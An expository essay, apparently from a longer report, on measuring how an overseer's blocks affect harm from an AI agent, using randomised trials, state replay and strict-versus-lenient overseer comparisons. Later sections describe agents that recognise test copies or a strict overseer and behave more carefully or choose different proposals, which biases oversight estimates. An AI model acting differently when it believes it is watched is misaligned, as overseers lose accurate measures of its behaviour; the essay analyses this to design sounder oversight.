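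SMARTs are slow, however. *A review of use of external data and update on reporting standards* covers 80 of them, 74 with two stages of randomisation. The completed trials had a median of 360 participants, and the median follow-up was 12 months.

A micro-randomised trial is much faster. It randomises the same person repeatedly, usually to decide whether a phone should send a message. HeartSteps V1, which *Effect-Invariant Mechanisms for Policy Generalization* describes, followed 37 adults for 42 days and randomised up to five times a day whether to suggest a walk. *Impact of Push Notifications on Physical Activity and Sodium Intake* reports a trial with hypertension patients that made 187,517 random decisions, with a median of 679 per participant. The trial found no significant effect of activity notifications on steps in the next hour. *Optimizing Engagement with Digital Mental Health Resources*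 sets out a plan to randomise visitors twice within a single website session. Some designs also include a learning algorithm, such as the bandit algorithm that selects the persuasive strategy in an example from *Designing digital health interventions with causal inference and multi-armed bandits*.

Repeated measurement without randomisation does not remove all confounding. *Realizing the potential of mobile interventions for education* notes that comparing a student with herself at different times controls for hidden causes that stay constant, but not for those that change. For example, students may be more aroused before they start multitasking because they already intend to do something more rewarding. Similarly, comparing folders on one shared drive would control for the drive's poor organisation, but not for a colleague having opened one of the folders this morning.

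Clinical trials therefore differ from trials on an AI agent mainly in cost and speed. *From Signal to Certainty* puts the median cost of a pivotal drug trial at about $19 million and the length of a phase 3 trial at about 38 months. Adding randomisation to oversight software is cheap, though it may allow some harm. But trials on an agent are faster only if outcomes appear quickly. *An Overview of Adaptive Designs and Some of Their Challenges* considers SMARTs probably unsuitable for diseases or treatments that take long to assess. Similarly, if an agent deletes a folder and nobody misses it until the annual accounts are due, the agent's designers will have to wait until then to record the outcome.

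### The price in lost work

The usual overseer would allow 12.6 harms in 100 proposals. Deciding by coin flip leads to 15, so the trial adds 2.4. (This calculation and the others below on the deletion example are not taken from a source.) With the coin, the agent deletes eight more in-use folders than usual, which adds 3.2 harms, but 32 more unused folders go to the archive, which prevents 0.8.

What designers get for this is an imprecise estimate. The standard error of the difference between the groups is

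√(0.20 × 0.80 / 50 + 0.10 × 0.90 / 50) ≈ 7.1 percentage points

on a true effect of 10 points. In about one trial in ten of this size, deletion would look no more harmful than archiving. Randomising 800 decisions reduces the standard error to 2.5 points, at a price of about 19 additional harms.

A trial of 100 tosses is too small to measure the effect well, but it could probably correct the worst mistake, which is to conclude from the ordinary log that blocking raises the harm rate. In the log, blocking appears to raise it by 21.4 points. If the trial found a 10-point reduction, which is near the truth, the two estimates would differ by 31 points, or about four standard errors after allowing for chance variation in both.

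Gasse and colleagues combine a small experiment with a large log, because acting many times just to see what happens is often impractical. They label each case by whether hidden information could have influenced the action, then fit one model to all the cases. The model includes a hidden variable that can affect actions in the log but not those in the experiment. They prove that the method is correct and that, given enough data, adding the log gives better guarantees than the experiment alone. They tested it on small synthetic problems.

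### Randomising only where it is safe

Randomly deciding whether to block a deletion that might destroy a year's work would be hard to justify. Clinical researchers restrict randomisation for similar reasons. *MCMTC*, a guide to choosing trial designs for digital health programmes, gives the example of a trial in which a phone prompts people who are trying not to smoke. The trial randomises whether to send a prompt, with a probability of 0.5, when the person isn't driving, and never sends one when they are.

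The equivalent for an overseer is a one-way design. The overseer decides first, and a coin flip then blocks some of the cases it would let through, but never removes a block. If the coin flip blocks half of the 740 folders the overseer would have let through, harm among the blocked ones falls from 7.0% to 3.5%, which prevents about 13 harms. The added blocks also cause interruptions and leave some folders in the archive for no reason.

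But this design reveals nothing about the 260 folders the overseer would have blocked, and most of the effect comes from those:

0.26 × 28.5 points + 0.74 × 3.5 points = 7.4 + 2.6 = 10 points

An agent that randomises its own proposals runs into the same limit. Designers can get past it only by sometimes withholding a block the overseer wanted, but they don't have to do this half the time. The last row of the table describes a design that adds random blocks as before and also withholds one in ten of the overseer's own.

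| Design | Change in expected harms | What it estimates | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin decides 100 proposals | +2.4 | Whole effect (10 points) | 7.1 points |
| Coin decides 800 proposals | +19.2 | Whole effect (10 points) | 2.5 points |
| Coin adds blocks to half of 740 let-through cases | −13.0 | Effect in those cases (3.5 points) | 1.6 points |
| The same, and withholds 26 of 260 blocks | −5.6 | Whole effect (10 points) | 2.9 points |

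The combined design is nearly as precise as 800 coin tosses, and it reduces total harm. That is partly an artefact of the example, in which every block halves the risk. Withholding 26 blocks still adds 7.4 harms, nearly all to people whose folders the overseer had correctly recognised as in use. Designers could withhold blocks only for folders with a backup, but the result would then apply only to such folders. Overseers may also decide less carefully once they know some of their blocks won't take effect.

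### Running the same situation twice

A patient can't both take a drug and go without it during the same week, but designers can come close to this with software by saving the system's state just before the overseer's decision and making two copies. They block the action in one copy, let it through in the other, and run both. If the copies are complete, whatever the overseer knew is the same in both, so it can't explain a difference in outcome. *Hierarchical Experimentalist Agents* (2026) describes a physics simulator in which two branches have a bit-identical past and differ only in one deliberate change.

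A paired comparison is also more precise. If designers save n proposals from the deletion example and run each branch k times, the standard error is

√((0.1375 / k + 0.0225) / n)

The first number is the chance variation in outcomes for a given folder, and the second is how much the effect of blocking varies between folders. With 100 saved proposals and one run of each branch, the standard error is 4.0 points. With five runs of each, it falls to 2.2 points, which is lower than 800 real coin tosses would give, without anyone losing work.

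In *Calibration Is Not Control*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) studied when an overseer should take over from a language-model agent. They replayed simulated household tasks up to a chosen point, then ran one branch in which the agent continued and another in which an expert took over. They also considered quitting, which they valued at zero. Many oversight systems intervene when the predicted risk of failure passes a threshold. But when the predicted risk was above 0.7, taking over was the best choice in 46% of cases and quitting in 48%, because the expert could no longer rescue many of the tasks. When the researchers trained the same kind of predictor on the results of takeovers instead of on failures, the average shortfall from the best available choice dropped from 0.51 to 0.09.

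Zhang and colleagues then tested a controller trained on such branches on 300 new tasks, with the model GPT-5.4 taking over instead of a perfect expert. The controller handed over 35% of tasks and 45% succeeded. The rule based on predicted failure handed over 48% and 37% succeeded. They can't say how much of the gain came from better handovers and how much from better decisions to quit. Running both branches used about twice the resources of letting the agent continue. In a separate test, a quarter of the additional branches gave 92% of the benefit.

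Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, applied the idea to an agent's failures in the simulated back office of an online shop. They restored the state before a chosen step, replaced the agent's action with one that another model proposed, and ran the agent from that point five times. As a control, they also replayed the original action five times and subtracted its success rate. Actions proposed by the best of 13 models raised the success rate by 51.3 percentage points over the control.

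The control is necessary because an agent may succeed on a second attempt without help. When Canale and Soulis restarted failed runs at random steps with the agent's own action, 27.7% of the continuations succeeded. Comparing the corrected runs only with the original failures would have wrongly credited such successes to the correction.

They also had five models supervise 87 runs live, allowing each model to replace at most one action per run. GPT-6.1 Sol raised success on the failing runs by 30.6 points when it supervised live, and by 45.2 points when it saw the whole run first and knew that it had failed. Replaying corrections chosen in hindsight can therefore overstate what an overseer would achieve live.

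### What a replay has to restore

If a saved state omits something that affects the outcome, the branches no longer show what would have happened in the original case. Researchers usually check for this by replaying the recorded steps and comparing the results with the original. *StateGuard* (2026), a system for agents that analyse data, discards a branch if anything differs before the deliberate change. Zhang and colleagues also verify each replay step by step, as do Canale and Soulis.

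Such checks can miss differences between a restored state and the original. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, restored 24 saved states of a test environment in which tools sometimes failed at random. The restored states matched the originals on every recorded measure, but the continuations differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when they failed 20% of the time. The saved states had left out the position in the sequence of random numbers. Five restored copies of each state always agreed with one another, so comparing copies would not have revealed the problem. After the position was saved too, all 24 continuations matched the original run.

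This test used a fixed script instead of an AI model, and the final score never changed, so it isn't clear how much such omissions matter in practice. The omission in the deletion example would be more serious, because a copy of the storage system contains the folder but not the colleague who plans to open it tomorrow, and whether deletion does any harm depends on that colleague. Sometimes designers can wait for the missing fact to emerge. If the overseer archives a folder and somebody asks for it the next day, they can add that request to both branches.

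Designers must also be able to reset the environment. They can restore a database or a test copy of a file system, but they can't undo an email that a customer has read. *CausalFlow* (2026) re-runs the later steps of a failed task where a program can execute them and otherwise predicts what would have happened. Those predictions depend on the quality of the model that makes them, and a model trained on the overseer's log could reproduce the confounding that the replay was meant to remove.

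The remaining difficulty is that language models often respond differently to the same input by chance. One solution is to keep the random events the same in both branches. *CG-World* (2026), a dataset for training models of simulated worlds, requires this for what it calls a strict counterfactual. In the deletion example, using the same random events would reduce the standard error for 100 pairs from 4.0 to 3.0 points, if everyone who loses work after archiving would also have lost it after deletion. Pakhomov and Nijkamp warn that exact replay may not be possible with models that run on a provider's servers.

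*Causal Agent Replay* (2026) instead runs each branch many times and compares the overall results. The number of runs needed depends on the task. When Zhang and colleagues repeated both branches five times at 144 saved points, the best choice changed at 4.2% of points in one environment and 8.3% in the other.

### When the agent changes

Both methods measure the effect of intervening on the agent that the designers tested. If they retrain it and only 5% of the folders it proposes to delete are now in use, the average effect of blocking falls from 10 points to

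0.05 × 40 + 0.95 × 2.5 = 4.4 points

The separate effects for in-use and unused folders, 40 and 2.5 points, haven't changed, so designers who recorded folder use during the experiment can update the average without rerunning it. Without a record of folder use, they have only the old average.

Agents can also respond very differently to the same interventions. *The Intervention Paradox* (Vasudev, Russak and colleagues, 2026) tested the same overseer on three agents. The overseer was a small model that predicted failure well, ranking a failing run as more likely to fail than a successful one about 94% of the time. When it expected failure, it either undid the agent's last action or added a warning. On a set of questions that require several steps of research, even the best version of this method lowered one agent's success rate from 64.0% to 38.5%, while another agent's stayed at 70.3%.

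Vasudev and colleagues explain the difference by how often interventions rescue a failing run and how often they disrupt a successful one. If p is the failure rate without interventions, r the share of failures they rescue and d the share of successes they disrupt, then

change in success rate = p × r − (1 − p) × d

They recommend estimating these numbers by running about 50 tasks with and without the overseer. In one pilot, on simulated household tasks, p was 89%, r about 12% and d about 56%, which implies a gain of about 4.5 points. On the full set of 202 tasks, the best version gained 2.8 points. The pilot correctly predicted a gain, but with so few successes to disrupt, its estimate of d can't have been precise. Designers would be wise to repeat a test like this whenever they retrain the agent.

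*UniIntervene++* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) builds repeated testing into robot training. The system periodically withholds automated help and measures how the robot does alone. The test periods lengthen after several successes and shorten if the robot strays too far or a safety problem occurs. A person can still take over at any time, which ends the test. Repeating the tests keeps the measurements recent, but they don't show what the robot would do with no supervision, because the worst attempts end early.

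Repeated randomisation may be too slow for an agent that changes often. Deciding 2% of the proposals in the deletion example by coin toss adds only about 0.5 harms per 1,000 proposals. But if the designers retrain the agent every 5,000 proposals, each version gets just 100 tosses, and the standard error is back to 7.1 points. Pooling results from several versions helps only if the effect has stayed about the same.

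The experiment can also change the agent if the agent loses reward for every block, as in RLIF. The one-way design raises the share of folders blocked from 90% to 95% for those in use and from 10% to 55% for unused ones, so blocks become a much weaker sign of danger. Designers know which blocks came from the coin, so they can prevent this by leaving those blocks out of the reward.

Results may also fail to carry over if the agent can tell a trial from ordinary work. A coin toss reduces this risk if it comes after the agent's proposal, because the agent can't adapt the proposal to the result. The agent may still behave differently if it knows that a trial is under way. A replay usually runs in a test copy of the system, which the agent may recognise, as the deceptive policy in Langlois and Everitt's experiment did.

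If an agent proposed to delete only unused folders whenever it recognised a test copy, replays that began before it chose its folders would give an estimate of 2.5 points for the effect of blocking, when the effect in ordinary work was 10. Designers could check for this gap by also tossing a coin to decide whether to block some live proposals, but 100 tosses would not reliably distinguish 2.5 points from 10. With 800 tosses, the gap would be three standard errors.

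## Comparing strict and lenient overseers

Withholding a block at random means overruling an overseer who may well be right. If several overseers differ in strictness, designers can avoid this by assigning proposals to them at random and letting each follow their own judgement. The strict and lenient overseers then review proposals that are alike on average, so any difference in harm should come from the strict overseer's additional blocks.

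Statisticians call a source of variation like this an instrument. It changes whether an intervention happens and affects the outcome in no other way. It appeals to designers because they don't need to know what the overseers saw.

### Doctors' habits and bail judges

*Preference-Based Instrumental Variable Methods for the Estimation of Treatment Effects* (Brookhart and Schneeweiss, 2007) discusses a study that used doctors' habits to compare two kinds of painkiller. Coxibs are supposed to be gentler on the stomach than older anti-inflammatory drugs. Doctors therefore tended to give them to patients at higher risk of bleeding, and several observational studies found no protective effect. But doctors also differ in which drug they prefer. To gauge this preference for each of 37,842 new users, the researchers looked at the last new prescription the same doctor had written for either kind of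 painkiller. They used this instead of a long-run average because marketing and safety debates were changing doctors' habits at the time.

Patients whose doctor had last prescribed a coxib were 22.8 percentage points more likely to get one. They were 0.21 points less likely to go into hospital with a bleed or ulcer within 60 days. If the doctor's habit matters only through the choice of drug, the whole drop comes from the patients whose drug it changed:

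−0.21 / 22.8 = −0.92%

That is about one fewer complication per 100 patients treated with coxibs. Researchers still use this instrument. *Triangulating Instrumental Variable, confounder adjustment and difference-in-difference methods for comparative effectiveness research* applies it to two classes of diabetes drug in the UK.

Economists do something similar with strict and lenient judges. Dobbie, Goldin and Yang (2018), in *The Effects of Pretrial Detention on Conviction, Future Crime, and Employment*, compared defendants who were assigned almost at random to bail judges who differed in how readily they detained people. They found that detention before trial makes conviction more likely, mainly because more defendants plead guilty.

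### The assumptions and the formula

Walker, Sanderson and colleagues (2024), in *Reading and conducting instrumental variable studies*, define an instrument by three assumptions, and list monotonicity among the options for a fourth. For overseers, they come to this:

- Relevance: the overseers differ in how often they block. Designers can check this in the log.
- Independence: nothing uncontrolled influences both who reviews a proposal and how much harm results. A rota could violate this if the strict overseer worked nights and the agent tidied riskier drives at night.
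- Exclusion: the choice of overseer affects harm only by changing whether a block happens.
- Monotonicity: the strict overseer blocks everything the lenient one would block, and more.

The first three assumptions alone give only a range for the effect, usually a wide one. With a suitable fourth, the Wald formula gives a single figure:

effect of blocking = [P(harm | strict) − P(harm | lenient)] / [P(blocked | strict) − P(blocked | lenient)]

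Suppose a coin toss assigns each of the agent's deletion proposals to one of two overseers, and each overseer reviews 1,000. These figures are again invented, and the calculations based on them do not come from any source.

| | Strict overseer | Lenient overseer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-use folders blocked | 95% | 70% | 25 points |
| Unused folders blocked | 30% | 5% | 25 points |
| All proposals blocked | 43% | 18% | 25 points |
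| Harm | 11.8% | 14.3% | −2.5 points |

The estimate is −2.5 / 0.25, which is correctly a 10-point reduction in harm. The ordinary comparison still gets the direction wrong, because when the designers pool the two logs, harm follows 22.8% of blocked proposals and 8.8% of the others. They can correct this error by using the reviewer's name, which takes almost no effort to record.

The estimate is imprecise, though. Its standard error is about 6 points with 2,000 proposals, and the designers would need about 12,500 proposals to match the 2.5-point standard error they could get from 800 coin tosses. Dividing by 0.25 multiplies the noise by four, and the noise would be greater still if the overseers were more alike.

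A large team of overseers creates a further problem because, as Goldsmith-Pinkham, Hull and Kolesár (2025) explain in *Leniency Designs*, an analyst usually has to estimate each decision-maker's strictness from the same cases whose outcomes are under study. If every overseer reviews only one proposal, each overseer's measured strictness is that one decision, and the method gives the same result as the ordinary comparison. If each reviews more, part of the bias remains. When the expected F-statistic, the usual measure of an instrument's strength, is 10, roughly a tenth of the ordinary bias is left. The remedy is to leave each case out when measuring the strictness of the overseer who decided it.

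### Which folders the estimate describes

The two overseers treat 250 of every 1,000 folders differently. The difference of 25 harms between them comes entirely from those 250, and the comparison provides no information about folders that both would block or both would let through.

The comparison gives the right average for all folders only because, in these figures, the strict overseer blocks 25 percentage points more of each kind. As a result, 50 of the 250 disputed folders are in use, the same one-in-five share as among all proposals. Walker and colleagues call this condition "no simultaneous heterogeneity". It holds when the cases whose treatment the instrument changes most don't benefit unusually much or little from treatment.

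Real overseers have no particular reason to satisfy it. In the table below, only the strict overseer varies.

| Strict overseer blocks | Additional blocks per 1,000 | Estimated effect of blocking on harm |
|---|---|---|
| 95% of in-use, 30% of unused | 50 in-use, 200 unused | −10 points |
| 95% of in-use, 10% of unused | 50 in-use, 40 unused | −23.3 points |
| 70% of in-use, 30% of unused | No in-use, 200 unused | −2.5 points |
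| 50% of in-use, 40% of unused | 40 fewer in-use, 280 more unused | +3.8 points |

The first three estimates are all correct for the disputed folders. But the designers can't tell which row they are in, because the log doesn't record folder use. They can describe the disputed folders only by recorded facts such as size or age. *Understanding the Assumptions Underlying Instrumental Variable Analyses* notes that some researchers object to such estimates altogether, on the grounds that nobody can identify the people they apply to.

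That objection is weaker if the designers want to know whether the lenient overseer should become as strict as the other, since the disputed folders are exactly the ones it would start blocking. The objection is much stronger if they want to know the unsupervised effect, which also depends on the folders that even the lenient overseer blocks.

The agent's coin flips between proposing deletion and proposing archiving are also an instrument. Applying the Wald formula to them again gives a 3.5-point reduction, but this estimate covers only folders the overseer would let through. A second, more lenient overseer provides evidence about some of the folders the first one blocks.

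### When the strict overseer is the less skilled one

In the last row of the table, blocking appears to increase harm, although it halves the risk for every folder. The strict overseer there blocks many unused folders but misses in-use ones that the lenient overseer would block, so monotonicity fails. The missed folders add 16 harms, more than the 7 that the other blocks prevent.

Monotonicity amounts to assuming that all decision-makers rank cases in the same order and differ only in where they set the threshold. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues give two reasons to doubt this: people weigh several criteria differently, and some are better at the job. They cite research on radiologists in which skill differences account for about 40% of the variation in leniency. Walker and colleagues report that surveys of doctors' preferences make a strict version of the assumption implausible.

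It is less clear how much this matters in practice. Courts sometimes assign a case to a panel of judges, which shows how different judges decide the same case. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues cite a study of such panels by Sigstad, which found that violations of monotonicity were common but too mild to bias the estimates much. Monotonicity can also be weakened when there are many decision-makers. It is then enough that, for each case, those who would grant the treatment are on average more lenient than those who would refuse it. Kolesár, Montiel Olea and Roth (2025) drop monotonicity altogether, but they get a range instead of a single estimate for the effects of a policy change, such as encouraging judges to release more defendants.

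Designers of an oversight system can send every proposal to both overseers and choose at random whose answer counts, which a patent office normally doesn't do. They then know which proposals are in dispute, and in which direction. In the original two-overseer example, about 500 of 2,000 proposals would be disputed if the strict overseer blocks everything the lenient one does. Comparing blocked with unblocked proposals among those 500 gives a standard error of 3.2 points instead of 6, and it doesn't rely on monotonicity. The random choice affects the outcome only where the overseers disagree, so no proposal that both consider dangerous goes through. This design doubles the reviewing time.

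### When the agent knows who is watching

Suppose now that the agent recognises the strict overseer and works more carefully under them. It leaves the same proposals and attracts the same blocks, but it handles each folder in a way that makes lost work easier to recover. Harm under the strict overseer falls by 3 points, from 11.8% to 8.8%. The Wald formula then gives

(8.8 − 14.3) / 0.25 = −22 points

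The true effect of blocking is still 10 points, apart from whatever the extra care itself changes. Exclusion has failed because the overseer's identity now affects harm other than through blocks. Brookhart and Schneeweiss derive the resulting error as this stray effect divided by the instrument's effect on treatment, here 3 / 0.25 = 12 points. To keep the error below 2 points, the designers would have to keep the stray effect below half a point.

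The error can also go the other way. If the agent gets careless because it relies on the strict overseer to catch its mistakes, and harm under that overseer rises by 3 points to 14.8%, blocking appears to increase harm by 2 points. The agent may also choose different folders to propose to the strict overseer. If only 10% of those are in use, that overseer's block rate drops to 36.5% and harm to 8.0%, and the estimate becomes a reduction of about 34 points.

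Statistical tests catch only some of these failures. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues propose checking for impossible results. An analyst can use a version of the Wald formula to estimate how often harm follows a block among the disputed folders, and a negative estimate means that an assumption has failed. In the example, the estimate should be 10%. When the agent is more careful, 30 fewer harms occur per 1,000 proposals, and the estimate turns negative only if more than 25 of those 30 would have followed a block. Otherwise the test misses the failure.

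Pooling data can also hide failures. *A Sharp Test for the Judge Leniency Design* (2024) re-examined data from Philadelphia, where an earlier study had used differences between bail magistrates to find that detention increased the likelihood of conviction by 13%. The test found no evidence against the design's assumptions in the data as a whole, but its results suggest that they hold for only some types of crime. Designers could likewise run such tests separately for each shared drive or type of folder.

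*An introduction to instrumental variable assumptions, validation and estimation* says that data cannot verify exclusion, but that effective double blinding ensures it in a randomised trial. The counterpart here is to hide the overseer's identity from the agent. Response times and the wording of comments can identify an overseer, so removing the name is not enough.

If the same overseer stays on for a whole shift, an agent can use the blocks it meets to infer whether that overseer is strict or lenient. After ten proposals, an agent that guessed "strict" whenever it had met three or more blocks would be right about 81% of the time. Choosing the overseer by a new coin toss for each proposal prevents this, because the agent can't use earlier blocks to predict who will review the next one.

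Assigning the overseer after the agent submits its proposal is a stronger safeguard, provided the agent can't predict the assignment. The agent then can't tailor the proposal to the overseer, just as a defendant can't tailor an alleged offence to a bail judge assigned afterwards. The agent may still know that half of all reviews are strict and adjust to that, but the adjustment affects both groups equally. The comparison remains unbiased, though the estimate describes an agent that has adjusted to that mix of reviews.

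Assigning the overseer late doesn't control for what the agent does after the decision. If the agent learns who approved a deletion, it can still vary how carefully it carries out the deletion. To prevent this, either the overseer's identity has to stay hidden until the outcome is recorded, or the software has to execute the approved action exactly as submitted.

Neither measure prevents the overseers from violating exclusion. A strict overseer might also phone the folder's owner, or send the agent advice along with an approval. Similarly, a doctor who prescribes an anti-nausea drug with a preferred chemotherapy distorts a comparison of side effects. Designers can limit the overseers to blocking or approving during the comparison. Otherwise, the result measures the combined effect of everything the overseers do differently, which may be worth knowing but isn't the effect of a block.

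### Past states as instruments

Some logs come from a single overseer or expert, so there are no others to compare them with. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Imitation Learning under Temporally Correlated Noise*, look for an instrument in the log's history. They study imitation learning, in which an agent learns to copy an expert's recorded actions, so they aim to recover what the expert would do in a given situation rather than how an action affects the outcome.

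Their main example is a pilot trying to fly a quadcopter straight in a persistent wind. The wind pushes the craft to the left, and a moment later the same wind is still bending its heading to the left. In the recording, being left of course goes together with heading further left, and an agent that copies this will swerve. In the model, with s for the state, a for the recorded action, π_E for the expert's policy and u for the hidden disturbance,

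a_t = π_E(s_t) + u_t + u_{t−1}

The disturbance u_{t−1} also affected the previous action, which helped produce the current state s_t. It therefore influences both the current state and the current action, whose relationship the agent is trying to learn. But the previous state, s_{t−1}, came before u_{t−1} and is independent of the disturbances in the current action. It also predicts the current state and affects the current action only through that state, so it qualifies as an instrument.

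In an invented example, a pilot steers back by half of any deviation from the course. Each action shifts the position by its full amount, and the disturbances are independent and equally large on average. Ordinary copying would teach the agent to correct only 25% of a deviation, while using the previous position as an instrument recovers the pilot's 50%.

Swamy and colleagues offer two algorithms for more complicated policies. One uses a simulator to generate a new current state from each recorded past state, then trains the agent on the simulated states paired with the recorded actions. The simulated state contains a different draw of the wind, which breaks the false link. The other needs no simulator and trains the agent against an opponent that tries to predict the agent's remaining errors from the past state, until it no longer can. On simulated control tasks, both algorithms did better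 than ordinary copying, and with enough data they nearly matched the expert on two of the tasks.

Swamy and colleagues list shared autonomy, in which a system assists a human user, as one application. The user's intended action corresponds to the pilot's intended heading, the executed action to the recorded one, and the assistance to the wind. An overseer's changes to an agent's actions are similar, but they fit the model only loosely because it adds the disturbance to the intended action, while a block replaces the action. Swamy and colleagues note that without additivity, an instrument gives only upper and lower limits.

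The method also requires knowing how long a disturbance lasts. If the wind in the example affects three actions in a row instead of two, the previous position is no longer independent of it, and using that position as an instrument gives a correction of 34% instead of 50%. Ordinary copying gives 16%. The position two steps back is valid and gives 50% again, but it is a weaker instrument, since its correlation with the current position is 0.56, compared with 0.84 for the previous position. Swamy and colleagues prove that the agent's guaranteed performance gets worse as the instrument weakens.

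Zeng, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *Confounded Causal Imitation Learning with Instrumental Variables*, found that the earlier algorithms did much worse when disturbances lasted for three actions. They propose choosing the instrument from the data. For each candidate past state, their method fits a policy and checks whether the remaining errors are independent of that state. However, if every relationship is linear and all the noise is normally distributed, even an invalid past state passes. Fitting the policy makes the errors uncorrelated with the candidate, which for such variables means they are independent. The quadcopter example is linear, so with normally distributed wind, one couldn't tell from the data that the previous position had given the wrong answer.

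Some hidden facts don't fade. *Causal confounds in sequential decision making* (Swamy, 2022) distinguishes passing disturbances from a fixed context, such as a stop sign that the driver saw but the car's sensors missed, and uses a different method for the latter. A folder that somebody uses all month is a fixed context, so no state in that month's log came before it.

Memory prolongs the effects of a temporary influence. An overseer who once let a disastrous deletion through may stay strict for weeks, and a state from before the disaster is a poor guide to the agent's current situation. An agent that keeps notes on past blocks also carries forward traces of the overseer's hidden information.

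Memory can also violate exclusion. In Teegavarapu and colleagues' robot study, people tended to take over once progress had stalled, so earlier states affected the decision directly, not only through the current state. If the log records what the agent and the overseer remember, designers can treat those memories as part of the current state. But then a past state that either still remembers is an input to the decision and can't serve as an instrument, so designers need a state from before their memories begin. The log may not go back that far if the overseer has watched the agent since its first day.

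## Using the overseer's choice as evidence of what is hidden

Adjustment, randomisation and instruments are all ways to cancel the influence of hidden information. But an overseer who acts on hidden information also reveals some of it. In the deletion example, 69% of the folders whose deletion the overseer blocks are in use, compared with 2.7% of those whose deletion it allows. An agent that can't see who uses a folder can still see what the overseer wants to do with it, and can treat that as evidence of whether the folder is in use.

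The value of this signal depends on the price of caution. Archiving has been free so far, so an agent could simply archive everything. Suppose instead that each archived folder costs the company as much as 10 percentage points of harm, say in storage fees and delays. The table shows the average cost per folder in points. (These figures and the other calculations below on the deletion example are not taken from a source.)

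| Overseer's choice | Share of folders | Cost of deleting | Cost of archiving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants to block | 26% | 56.9 | 38.5 |
| Would let through | 74% | 7.0 | 13.5 |

An agent that ignores the overseer loses 20 points whether it deletes everything or archives everything. If it archives what the overseer wants to block and deletes the rest, it loses 15.2 points, 12.6 from harm and 2.6 from archiving. An agent that could see folder use for itself would lose 14.0 points, so the overseer's choice alone provides 4.8 of the 6 points that could be saved.

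### A gambler's urge and a doctor's prescription

To use the signal, the agent picks the action a with the highest value of

E[Y_a | x, a′]

Here Y_a is the reward if action a were taken, x is what the agent observes, and a′ is the action that someone with other information intends. An ordinary experiment estimates E[Y | x, do(a)], which averages over all values of a′.

Zhang and Bareinboim (2022), in *Can Humans Be out of the Loop?*, build on a 2015 paper on bandits with unobserved confounders, in which Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl called the intended action an intuition. A simplified version of Schulte and Poupart's drunken gambler example, with invented figures, illustrates the idea. The gambler is drunk half the time, and leans towards the left slot machine when sober and the right one when drunk, without knowing why. The casino knows why, and sets whichever machine attracts him to pay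 out 10% of the time and the other 50%. A trial that assigned him machines by coin toss would find that both pay out 30% of the time, so his choice would seem not to matter. Yet he could win half his games by noticing which machine he is about to play and playing the other one.

In Zhang and Bareinboim's own example, a physician repeatedly measures a patient's corticosteroid level and decides whether to give a drug. The physician also knows the patient's mood and finances, which affect how well the treatment works but which the hospital hides from the agent for privacy reasons. The physician uses this knowledge badly. Averaging the example's figures over mood and finances gives these chances of good health at a visit:

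| Corticosteroid level | Physician's choice | Always or never giving the drug | Opposite of the physician's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 25% | 55% | 85% |
| High | 15% | 45% | 75% |

An agent with a complete model of the treatment but no access to the physician does hardly better than chance. In simulation, an agent that saw the physician's choice and did the opposite collected about 62% more reward. The physician's choices are worse than random, but they are useful because they carry information about what is hidden.

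Zhang and Bareinboim prove that the best policy using the human's choice is never worse than the best policy without it, since the agent can always ignore the choice. They also prove that removing the human loses nothing when the human's decisions depend only on things the agent also observes. Their earlier paper, *Human-Assisted Agent for Sequential Decision-Making*, called agents that use the human's choice "human-assisted" and agents that don't "human-replacing". The same result explains why an AI agent that keeps all its inputs learns nothing from its own intended action, whereas the gambler's urge helps him only because he can't see what causes it.

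The gain from advice is roughly proportional to how often it is available. In the simulation, an agent that could consult the physician 10% of the time got 11% of the benefit of full access, and one that could consult the physician half the time got 46%.

If the hidden factors are new at every step, the agent can treat the overseer's choice as one more part of the state and use standard algorithms. Otherwise it has to keep a running estimate of what is hidden. For instance, if the overseer blocked the deletion of a folder yesterday, that is still evidence about the folder today.

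### Randomising after the overseer has chosen

An ordinary log contains only half of the outcomes the agent needs. It has cases where the agent archived folders the overseer wanted to block, and cases where it deleted folders the overseer let through. It has no cases where the agent deleted a folder the overseer wanted to block, or archived one the overseer would have let through.

*Sequential Counterfactual Decision-Making Under Confounded Reward* (Skalnes, 2022) explains counterfactual randomisation with a driving example. Doc turns a steering wheel left or right. Rob, a computer in the wheel, senses Doc's choice and sometimes sends the car the other way. To learn how going right would turn out when Doc wants to go left, Rob counts how often the outcome was good when Doc chose left and the car went right. This requires that Rob senses the choice accurately and that road conditions don't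 change before the car turns. Bareinboim and colleagues distinguish this kind of learning from the usual online and off-policy modes.

The earlier design, which adds random blocks and withholds one in ten of the overseer's own blocks, already does the same with an overseer. The difference is that the analysis keeps the results separate for each choice the overseer made instead of averaging them.

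The average for each group is less precise than the overall average. Deleting a folder the overseer wants to block scores 18.5 points lower than archiving it. If the designers withhold 26 of 260 blocks, the standard error of that difference is about 10 points, so they would need several such batches to be confident that following the overseer gives better results. The ordinary log can supply the other half of the data. When Zhang and Bareinboim started their agent with 5,000 logged cases, it settled on a good policy after 2 episodes instead of 25.

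Skalnes points out that when several choices are made in a row, changing one can affect the later ones. If Rob changes Doc's turn signal, he sees how Doc steers after the change, not how Doc would have steered without it. Likewise, an overseer whose first block was withheld may judge the next proposal differently. Designers can still estimate how well a given rule for reversing decisions works, but Skalnes leaves open how to use that estimate to infer the outcomes that would have followed the overseer's undisturbed choices.

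### Super-policies

In *Blessing from Human-AI Interaction*, Wang, Shi and Qi (2026) define a super-policy as a policy that takes the other party's choice as an input. They prove that the best super-policy is at least as good as both the human's own decisions and the best policy that ignores the human. In a small example, a human acts on a hidden fact but ignores a recorded one, while the agent sees only the recorded one. The human scores 0.6, the agent alone 0.4, and the super-policy 1.0. If the human mistakes the hidden fact for its opposite, the human's score drops to −0.6, but the super-policy still scores 1.0.

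With the costs in the table above, however, the best super-policy is always to do what the overseer wants. Its cost of 15.2 is lower than that of an agent acting alone, but the company already gets that result by letting the overseer's blocks take effect, so the agent must contribute something of its own to improve on the overseer.

Suppose the agent knows that archiving carries a penalty of 2 points for half the folders and 18 for the other half. Both halves have the same mix of in-use and unused folders, and the overseer ignores the difference in penalty. The best super-policy then archives all the folders with the 2-point penalty and follows the overseer on the rest.

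| Who decides | Average cost |
|---|---|
| Agent alone | 16.0 |
| Overseer | 15.2 |
| Agent, using the overseer's choice | 14.6 |

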